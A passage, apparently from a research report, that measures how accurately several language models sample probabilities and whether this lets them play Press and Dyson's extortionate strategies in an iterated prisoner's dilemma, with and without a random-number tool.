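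The models' quotas were too inaccurate for extortion. Across all the unequal probabilities, Gemma chose the less likely letter 361 times when it should have been about 666, and Haiku chose it 5 times instead of 166. An extortioner would also have to keep a separate count for each outcome.

With the random-number tool, all six models came close to the stated probabilities. Their average errors ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. A model that knew the four probabilities and used the tool every round could therefore probably carry out an extortionate strategy.

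An extorting model would still have to control its cooperation rates precisely. If it played Press and Dyson's example but cooperated 3 percentage points too often after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the responder, its extortion factor against a constant cooperator would fall from 3 to about 2.3. A larger φ would reduce the effect of such errors. An experimenter could avoid the problem by having a script draw the moves while the model writes the messages.
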